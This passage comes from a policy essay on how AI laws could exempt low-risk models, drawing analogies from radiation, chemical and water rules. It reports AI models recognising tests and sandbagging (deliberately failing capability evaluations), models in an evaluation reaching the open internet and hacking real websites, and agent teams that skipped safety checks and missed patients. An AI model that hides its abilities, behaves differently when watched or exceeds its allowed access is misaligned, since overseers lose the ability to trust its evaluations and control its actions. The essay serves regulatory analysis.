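A legislature could schedule automatic reductions in the limit to match algorithmic progress. But if the limit fell sixfold each year, it would drop from 10^26 to about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. A training run of that size would cost around $320,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, and less if chips became cheaper. Many university groups could raise that much, so a limit that kept up with algorithms would soon cover the people it was supposed to exempt.

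The growing number of models above the limit creates pressure to raise it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concluded that regulators must either cope with them all or raise the limit over time. A regulator may have too many models above the limit to examine while developers build equally dangerous ones below it.

Heim and Koessler listed reasons to raise or lower the limit. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Regulators might raise it if they learned that the models just above it posed little risk, or if the rules had begun to burden small developers. Regulators should also consider whether attackers have become more numerous or society better defended. These reasons are sensible, but regulators have no formula for weighing them and must use their judgment. The FRONTIER Act would restrict regulators further by allowing only increases.

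Some critics doubt that compute belongs in these rules at all. Heim and Koessler single out the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that limits based on it may quickly become obsolete. They replied that her paper lacked nuance about what the limits are for. That is a reasonable response to the complaint that compute cannot determine which safeguards a model needs, because a limit used as a first filter only has to select models for evaluation. The reply is less convincing on obsolescence, since an outdated filter would not select the dangerous model. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this worry is well founded.

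The disclosure also matters for international agreements. Many proposals would have inspectors monitor large groups of chips. backslashN pointed out that one of them, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every group large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored chips could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that a model as strong as Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the latest methods.

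Dropping compute without a replacement would still be a mistake. Regulators can't measure a model's capabilities before it exists, and other candidates, such as pretraining loss, also have problems. Kaplan credited most recent progress to algorithms but called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Heim and Koessler's principle that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties suggests a better use for a fixed compute limit. A legislature could set a low limit, perhaps 10^24 operations, and require developers above it only to send the regulator a short notice of the model's compute, training data and purpose. The notice would cost a small developer very little. If evidence of danger appeared later, the regulator could use these notices to find models that the current American limits leave out, including some specialised ones.

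## Exempting models by tested capability or by comparison

Regulators can use compute to choose which models to examine, but someone still has to find out what those models can do. A developer can name a dangerous ability, test for it, and apply only ordinary safeguards if the model falls short. It can also show that a new model is no more capable than an older one already judged safe. The largest developers use both methods on their own models, and European law gives some weight to each.

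### What a model must fail to do

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes practice at member companies. These developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

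The first threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is "High". In biology and chemistry, a model stays below it if it can't help a novice create a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 could. In cybersecurity, the model must be able neither to carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target nor to find and exploit important software flaws automatically. Google DeepMind, in its September 2025 framework, set its biological threshold at the point where a model helps people with modest resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic has a threshold for AI research as well as for weapons. A model reaches the AI research threshold when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

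These thresholds describe abilities, and none of the companies assigns them a probability of disaster. They are still closer to measuring risk than a FLOP count is, because each refers to a particular way of causing harm.

The developer decides whether its own model has crossed the capability threshold. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer".

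That policy also called for a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements after training. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, they alone would produce a fourfold increase in about nine months. In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports, and the one from August 2026 covers models as they stood on 15 July.

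Capability tests are sometimes inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold. EFSA is similarly cautious with unfamiliar types of chemicals.

### From quick tests to simulated attacks

Developers often start with automated question sets, which are quick to run but give limited evidence. If a model does well on these, developers may run a *bottleneck assessment*, in which experts identify a skill that most would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique, and developers test whether the model can supply it. If it can, they may add safeguards as a precaution or run a *threat simulation*, in which novices attempt a harmless version of an attack with and without the model's help.

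Small simulations can easily miss a real effect. If 20 percent of novices would succeed without the model and 30 percent with it, a trial with 50 people in each group would fail to find a statistically significant difference about four times in five. A developer could then truthfully report no significant effect, even though the model had raised the success rate by half.

A model may also score low because it refuses to answer. A model trained to decline questions about weapons may fail a weapons test even though it could answer the questions. Anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to remove the refusals, so the forum advises developers to distinguish refusals from a lack of ability.

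### Exemption by comparison

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a comparison can support an exemption if the new model is less capable than one that was safe without special safeguards, or if it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards and the developer gives it similar ones. The second argument would not work for a new model with published weights if the older model was safe only because its developer monitored how people used it.

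The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, has a version of this exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must expect the new model to create no route to serious harm that is materially different from those of the reference model. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, except by a negligible margin or through minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer is then excused from some requirements, including bringing in independent evaluators.

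The obvious danger is a chain of comparisons. Suppose a developer tests its first model fully and finds that it solves 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks. Each later model solves 10 percent more tasks than the one before, and the developer treats every increase as minor:

20 percent × 1.1^10 = 52 percent

| Model | Tasks solved | Increase over previous model | Increase over first model |
|---|---|---|---|
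| First | 20% | – | – |
| After 1 step | 22% | 10% | 10% |
| After 2 steps | 24% | 10% | 21% |
| After 5 steps | 32% | 10% | 61% |
| After 10 steps | 52% | 10% | 159% |

Measurement error makes this worse. If the set has 200 tasks, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about four percentage points, so nobody could distinguish the first step from chance. But comparing the last model directly with the first would reveal the change.

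The code guards against this by limiting which models can serve as a reference. The reference model must have completed the code's full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out. On a natural reading, a model that took the lighter route cannot become the reference for the next one. The exception for older models offers weaker protection because they may never have had such an assessment, though the developer must have no good reason to think their risks are unacceptable.

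Even with a fixed reference, comparison can also miss risks because two models can have the same general scores while one is much better at something dangerous, just as closely related dioxins differ in toxicity. The forum accepts that a model with a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if it scores lower on the usual tests.

### Rebutting the European presumption

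The AI Act instead lets developers argue that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is an exception that poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that limit, or of learning that they will. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

This is a better procedure than letting developers judge themselves. The developer, which has the information, bears the burden of proof, as a business does under California's Proposition 65, and a public body decides. But the standard is still relative to the most advanced models, so a developer's case may become easier to make as its competitors improve, even if its own model stays the same.

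### Tests that stop too early

Most tests of AI agents limit how many tokens a model can use per task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how this limit affects results. It used 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. For each task, it compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to complete it.

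Tasks that take a person ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens (roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0). A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which matter most for judging whether a model could carry out a serious attack.

With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80 percent chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a person about two hours; with 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. If a law exempted models that could not reliably complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, these models would be exempt if tested with the smaller budget but not the larger one. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the larger budget costs $250 per attempt, which many criminals could afford.

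AISI also built a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into. No model broke in with fewer than 30 million tokens. Progress over the past year also looked about 60 percent faster when models could use 50 million tokens than when they could use 2.5 million.

More tokens do not always help. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget, and AISI has tested the link with task length only in software and cybersecurity. The practical approach is to keep raising the budget until the score levels off. An exemption needs evidence of the most a model can do, and a score that is still rising when the test ends gives only a lower bound.

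A test result should have an expiry date because token prices fall. An exemption might be reasonable while the tokens for an attack cost $100,000 but unreasonable once they cost $1,000, even though the model has not changed.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2025 Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though less reliably than people. This ability threatens any test that relies on a model behaving the same way outside it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

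Anthropic argued that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines its tests for misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it could undermine them considerably, especially if the model was dangerous. That is the right case to worry about, because dangerous models are the ones a regulator wants the tests to catch.

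Tests of ability are somewhat harder for a model to fool, because to look less capable it would have to fail on purpose (*sandbagging*) consistently across many tasks. Developers can look for this by varying the questions and comparing different kinds of test, but it is less certain that they would notice it. thezvi pointed out that in an Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review after the events at OpenAI.

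### Thresholds that change

Developers can revise thresholds they set themselves. In the August report, Anthropic described new wording for two of its thresholds, those for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. thezvi found the research wording harder to follow but acceptable. He was more concerned about the weapons threshold, which now covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts, not other ways it might help. He also thought it odd that the report did not include cyberattacks among its main threats.

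In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep information from competitors, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

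On 9 November the company wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had itself met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction.

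The November decision is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic reworded the research threshold to avoid ever meeting it. It also seems a sensible way to run an exemption, because a company that waits for a finished model to fail a test will act late. For the weapons threshold, however, a narrower definition could leave a dangerous model exempt without anybody breaking a rule.

thezvi expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act cautiously if a model looks dangerous without crossing it. He doesn't think rules should never be relaxed, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them when a decision is pending. Regulators relax their rules too. But when the FDA loosened its cancer threshold in the 1970s, it published the proposal, took comments and gave its reasons. A law could require the same of developers, and judge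 any model already in training by the old wording.

### Pretraining loss as a measure

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that needs no list of dangerous tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by their *pretraining loss*, meaning their loss after the first stage of training. For each token in a text the model has not seen, the developer records the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

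loss = average of −log(probability of the actual next token)

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47 percent.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He meant the limits to slow the development of the most advanced models, but a legislature could also use a loss limit to exempt any model whose loss stayed above it.

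Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms. A developer that finds a more efficient method gets a lower loss from the same number of operations, so a loss limit would not weaken over time as a FLOP limit does. Loss can also show sudden changes. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

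Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to a limit based on loss.

His first point was that loss does not capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported his main evidence, which compares OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests.

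| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the pretraining scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although the models came out almost three years apart. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to show the least a model can do and doesn't set an upper limit on what it might do. Loss is therefore less suitable for exemptions than for research, because an exemption depends on that upper limit.

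Kaplan's second objection was that developers could manipulate the number. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his argument that changes to the training method could worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite because it gives a probability of zero to any token with a Z in it. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it harder to judge a change to the training objective or to the way text is divided into tokens, which a developer might have good reasons to make.

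Third, he warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. An exemption based on loss would create the same incentive, because a small developer could stay exempt by putting all its effort into reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

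Larsen and colleagues list four problems that Pachocki had already raised himself, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the neglect of progress outside pretraining. Each company now measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix that fairly easily with a shared set of texts. They support the proposal despite its gaps because they want AI progress to slow down soon and think others could improve the standard. Gaps are more serious in an exemption, because developers can use them to avoid every other duty.

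### Capability indices

Kaplan would track the finished model's capability with a figure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, test whether the model can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants auditors inside the companies to check the figures.

Unlike loss, a capability index captures gains from reinforcement learning, but its scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law exempted models scoring below 155, nobody could tell from that result whether Gemini 3 Pro qualified. A cautious rule would require the top of the interval to fall below the threshold, so a developer with too little test data would lose the exemption.

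An average can also hide a jump in one ability. thezvi compared Anthropic's Mythos 5 with an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index, which he equated with about a month of progress. On a test of how well the models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. A regulator worried about automated AI research would learn much more from the second result.

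### Better than compute, but at what price?

Despite these faults, capability tests track risk better than training compute does. Even a mediocre test would have shown that the Claude models below California's compute limit included some of the most capable available. Many of the faults, including small testing budgets, refusals and sandbagging, make a model look weaker than it is, so a regulator can compensate with larger budgets and a margin below the dangerous level. The margin won't help with a danger that nobody has thought to test for, or with failures so rare that no practical number of trials would reveal them.

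Tests cost more than counting operations, and the burden falls unevenly. If a developer ran 78 tasks of the kind AISI uses, once each, and every run used the full 50 million tokens at $5 per million, the bill would be:

78 × 50 × $5 = $19,500

Ten attempts at each task would cost $195,000, and a single attempt at each would cost $19,500. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^23 about $70,000, so a single attempt at each task would add 0.3 percent to the cost of the larger run and 28 percent to the smaller one. These are illustrative upper figures, since many attempts would finish early and small models are cheaper to operate. A trial with human novices would be much more expensive. Paying 100 people $200 a day for five days costs $100,000, excluding laboratory rental, and a small developer may have no biologist to design the trial.

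Comparison is most useful for small developers. The Frontier Model Forum considers it usually enough for models behind the frontier, and many small developers start from someone else's public model. A government institute could thoroughly test the most popular public models and publish the results. A developer that adapted one would then only need to show that its version was no more dangerous than the original when tested on the same tasks with the same token budget.

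## When many exempt activities add up

An adapted model may be no more dangerous than the original, but a popular model can have thousands of adapted versions. If each is exempt because it adds little risk, a regulator still has to ask how much risk they add together. Existing rules deal mostly with the simplest case, in which harms *add up*, so twice as many activities do twice as much damage. Activities can also *interact*, so that each does more or less harm because the others are present. If they share a flaw, many can fail at the same time (*correlated failure*).

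### Ten microsieverts for everyone

Suppose an exempt product gives 100,000 people a dose of 10 microsieverts each in a year. At a risk of 5 percent per sievert:

100,000 people × 0.00001 Sv = 1 person-sievert

1 person-sievert × 0.05 deaths per person-sievert = 0.05 deaths

That is one death for every 20 years of use. If the product reached 300 million people, the total would be 3,000 person-sieverts, with 150 expected deaths a year. The product would meet a limit on individual dose in both cases, but 3,000 person-sieverts is 300 times the collective limit in the NRC's abandoned 1990 policy.

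Many radiation experts consider such sums meaningless. In 2007 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most national rules follow, recommended against calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations. Nobody has observed harm at 10 microsieverts, so the calculation multiplies a very uncertain risk per person by a very large population. Nobody could check the result, because 150 extra deaths would be too few to detect among the roughly 600,000 Americans who die of cancer each year.

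The problem with this advice is that regulators used the same model to call 10 microsieverts trivial. If the model is good enough to show that one person's risk is one in two million, it is hard to see why it should not apply when 300 million people each face that risk. Doubts about the model reduce the estimate without eliminating it. A regulator who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the model holds at these doses, and expects no harm otherwise, should still expect 50 deaths a year. The sum is a poor prediction, but a regulator needs something like it to distinguish a product found in 100 million homes from one found in 1,000.

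### Eight weak oestrogens

Under the linear model, the combined effect of several small doses is the sum of their separate effects. For many chemicals, it can be much larger. Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) showed this with eight chemicals that weakly imitate oestrogen, including bisphenol A (used in plastics) and genistein (found in soya). They tested the chemicals on yeast cells with a human oestrogen receptor, which produce a measurable signal when something activates the receptor.

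The researchers measured each chemical alone, then mixed all eight in proportion to their potency so that no single one would dominate. Each was below the highest concentration that had shown no effect, and below the concentration that produces 1 percent of the maximum effect. The mixture still had a substantial effect. Adding up the eight separate effects greatly underestimated the result, while adding up the doses, adjusted for potency, predicted it very well.

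A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a chemical's effect, as a share of the maximum, is *d*² ÷ (1 + *d*²), where *d* is the dose divided by the dose that produces half the maximum effect. If *d* is 0.1 for each chemical:

One chemical: 0.1² ÷ (1 + 0.1²) = 1 percent

Eight chemicals: 0.8² ÷ (1 + 0.8²) = 39 percent

Adding the separate effects of the eight chemicals would give only 8 percent of the maximum effect, but together they produce more than a third of it. A test that could not detect a 1 percent effect would show no effect from any of them alone. The combined effect is so large because the chemicals act on the same receptor, so the cell responds as if it had received eight times the dose of one chemical. They do not have to strengthen each other.

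Living animals can respond in the same way. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* reports that oestrogenic chemicals produced an effect of more than 50 percent when combined at concentrations that had no effect individually. Adding doses does not always predict a mixture's effect exactly. Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2012), in *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays*, tested mixtures of up to 17 chemicals to investigate small deviations from additivity found in earlier studies. Mao, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of individual and combined estrogenic effects of bisphenol, nonylphenol and diethylstilbestrol*, warned that some mixtures may be more toxic than addition predicts, which would be a true interaction.

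These experiments used chemicals that act on the same target, and there is less reason to add the doses of chemicals that do harm in unrelated ways. But even if a chemical has a safe dose, that dose protects people only when they are not also exposed to other chemicals that act on the same target.

### American rules against combining

American radiation law adds doses in much the same way. Under CustomsMobile's *10 CFR 30.70*, a product that contains several radioactive isotopes is exempt only if the following sum is no more than 1:

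concentration of isotope A ÷ limit for A + concentration of isotope B ÷ limit for B + …

A product with 60 percent of the limit for one isotope and 50 percent of the limit for another has a total of 110 percent, so it does not qualify for exemption, although either isotope alone would.

A separate rule covers people who buy several exempt sources. Except in devices in use before May 1999, 10 CFR 30.18 forbids anyone to combine exempt quantities so that the total exceeds the limit "for purposes of producing an increased radiation level" (FindLaw, *Exempt quantities*). Suppliers must also print a warning on the label that includes the words "Exempt Quantities Should Not be Combined", according to CustomsMobile's *10 CFR 32.19*.

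The ban, as worded, depends on purpose, so a laboratory that keeps 20 exempt sources in one cupboard to save space does not seem to break it, even if the radiation nearby is just as strong as if someone had combined them deliberately. This spares ordinary users from keeping records, but a regulator has to prove what someone intended. The ban is also hard to enforce when nobody knows who owns the sources. In the mid-1990s David Hahn, a teenager in Michigan, collected americium from smoke detectors and thorium from lantern mantles to try to build a reactor in a garden shed. Anyone could own these products without a licence, and the EPA had to clean up the site.

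### Kentucky's exemptions

The American rules on exempt quantities restrict users. A 2008 ruling on water pollution put the burden on the agency that approves the exemptions. Federal rules require states to protect water that is cleaner than it needs to be for fish and swimming. Before a state allows new pollution there, it normally has to find that the pollution is necessary for important economic or social development. Kentucky exempted five kinds of discharge from this review because it considered them insignificant:

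- expansions that raised a permit holder's pollution by less than 20 percent
- industrial discharges at less than half the concentration that a normal permit allows
- domestic sewage that met limits on seven pollutants
- storm water under general permits
- waste from large livestock operations

The EPA examined each exemption separately, called each insignificant and approved them all. In *Kentucky Waterways Alliance v. Johnson* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that this did not answer the legal question, which was whether the exemptions "together permit significant degradation". The federal rule protected the water, so it did not matter which exemption had let a pollutant in. The EPA had also often left out its estimates of how much clean water would be lost, so the judges could not tell whether it was reasonable to call the exemptions "insignificant".

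The judges sent the decision back so that the EPA could calculate the combined effect of Kentucky's exemptions, but did not find that the exemptions were too generous. They also rejected a sixth exemption, for coal mining, because the EPA had relied on an informal promise from Kentucky to review those discharges anyway.

The exemption for expansions shows how a small percentage can grow. If a factory expanded its discharge by 19 percent at each of five permit renewals, and each increase counted from the previous level, the total would be:

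1.19^5 = 2.4 times the original discharge

A limit based on how much pollution the river can absorb would avoid this problem if it covered all discharges together. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2003) accepted a related measure, which let discharges use up to 10 percent of a river's remaining capacity for pollution before a full review. This measures the loss to the river instead of the growth of one factory. But if ten factories each used 10 percent of the capacity left by the one before, only about 35 percent of the original capacity would remain, so a regulator would still need a cap on the total.

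An agency that exempted small AI models, small companies and research projects under separate rules would face the same question as the EPA. It might have good evidence that each exemption was harmless and still not know how much risk they allowed in total. However, the ruling concerned exemptions that an agency had approved, and would not stop a legislature from writing several into a statute.

### What counts as one model?

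A compute limit needs a rule for deciding which training to add together, and the most detailed one is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under this rule, all of the developer's own work counts towards a single model, from the start of the first large training run through every later update. A developer therefore cannot restart the count by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. A preliminary version left this gap open for a developer's own large modifications, which it would have treated as distinct models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

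Spreading a run over five data centres instead of one doesn't change its total either, because the Commission's formula depends only on how much computing the chips do.

The rule is much looser when another company modifies the model. That company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it can't find out or estimate that figure, the cut-off is a third of the relevant legal limit, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission chose a relative cut-off because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers will pass the cut-off only in exceptional circumstances.

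This leaves a gap when several companies work on a model in turn. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the limit for systemic risk, and three companies each add 2.5 × 10^24:

9 × 10^24 + 3 × 2.5 × 10^24 = 1.65 × 10^25 FLOP

Training the final model has taken well over 10^25 FLOP in total, but none of the companies has added a third of the original model's compute. If the first developer had done all the work, it would have had to notify the Commission. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the underlying test is whether a company has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute limit. Both safeguards depend on somebody noticing the change, and the Commission might not hear from any of the three companies.

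The table shows how the guidelines treat common ways of dividing up the work.

| What happens | What counts towards the model's total |
|---|---|
| A developer fine-tunes its own model several times | All of it |
| A developer merges the weights of models it trained separately | The training of every model it merged |
| A developer trains a model on private text from another model | Generating the text, including text it discards, but not training the other model |
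| Another company makes a small modification | Normally creates no new duties for that company |
| A developer trains several models and runs them as a team | Each model separately |

Adding up all compute would also have drawbacks. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* that merging two models may add their compute without adding much capability, so a strict rule could discourage a useful technique. They suggested letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20 percent of the total. The limit needs to cover these operations together because a developer could otherwise divide a large operation into many minor ones.

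### Teams of agents

An AI *agent* is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as writing code or sending messages. Running nine copies of a model as a team does not change its training compute, and a test of one copy may not show how the team will behave.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of the same model. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even perfect software that treated only 27 patients, all with sepsis, would be too expensive:

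(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided up the work. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by single agents, which meant missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only five for Opus 4.1 and about one for Sonnet 4.6.

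In a second task, agents built software to recommend news articles, and the most-viewed articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Because the gap varies this much between models, a regulator could not test a single agent and subtract a standard amount to account for teamwork.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software or to try to fix harm they found. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. That gap fell to four points after the researchers accounted for whether agents tested the software, discovered harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fit the news task less well. Another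 model assessed these behaviours from transcripts and was given the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its assessments.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification. All the agents were Claude models, so other developers' models might behave differently.

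The agents in that study shared a goal, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents served different users who competed for something scarce. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from three developers, usually with 20 runs of each scenario. In one arrangement, a single agent served every user. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could exchange messages. The first two rows of the table give the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result. The third gives the percentage of urgent patients whom agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

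| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue of software changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did. Agents usually sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. When a check blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73 percent of the runs they had previously failed, compared with 45.5 percent when the researchers reran them without the check.

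Larger teams also had a larger share of idle agents. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis task, although the scenarios differed between team sizes.

Teams were not always worse than single agents. With better instructions, Opus 5 teams in the clinic reached 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for a single agent without those instructions. Opus 5 teams there also did better when they could not message each other. But a remedy that worked in one setting could fail in another. Adding a leader helped with the computing budget, while letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference to meals and trips.

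Neither study measured catastrophic risk, and a missed appointment is much less serious than a cyberattack, though Paliskara and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as serious harm from a group of agents. The results are still a good reason not to exempt a team of agents just because one agent passed a test. An exemption could cover only the arrangement the developer tested, including the number of agents, their tools and who is responsible for the whole system. A developer that changed any of these would need new evidence, much as the IAEA expects an exempt user to avoid changes that would invalidate the exemption.

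### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model can also cause trouble without communicating. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents with identical prompts each had to send a job to service A or service B, or wait. A could complete six jobs and B two, so the group could complete eight. The agents did not know these capacities, but in one version they all learned that A had recently completed a job. When every agent in a group reasonably chose A, the group completed only six jobs. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 81 percent, and B otherwise, the group would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

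The stakes there were small, but the same pattern could defeat a safety margin. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day, and its staff can contain at most ten failures at once. On average, one copy fails per day. If the failures are independent, more than ten will occur together on about one day in 100 million. If the copies fail only when an unusual input makes them all fail, the average is the same, but all 1,000 fail together on one day in 1,000.

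Neither adding up the expected harm nor testing one copy more carefully would distinguish these cases, because the total harm and the failure rate of each copy are the same in both. The regulator would need to know how many copies are running and what they have in common, including their weights, instructions and data feeds. A second copy that checks the first may share its blind spots, so it is a weaker safeguard than an independent check. The number of users, which Bommasani and colleagues suggested as another possible threshold, would at least indicate roughly how widely a shared flaw could spread.

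## Rare catastrophes and the limits of small probabilities

If a thousand copies of a model can all fail on one rare day, a regulator has to ask how bad that day would be as well as how rare. A cut-off based on probability alone leaves out the first question. Suppose a regulator ignored every accident with a chance of one in a million a year or less:

1/1,000,000 per year × 10 deaths = 0.00001 deaths per year

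1/1,000,000 per year × 100,000,000 deaths = 100 deaths per year

The cut-off treats these accidents alike, although the second has an expected toll 10 million times higher. To make the expected tolls equal, the regulator would have to require a probability of one in 10 trillion for the second. Any fixed cut-off has this fault if the possible harm is unlimited, because a large enough death toll can make the expected toll high at any probability above zero.

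### Capping the dose from unlikely events

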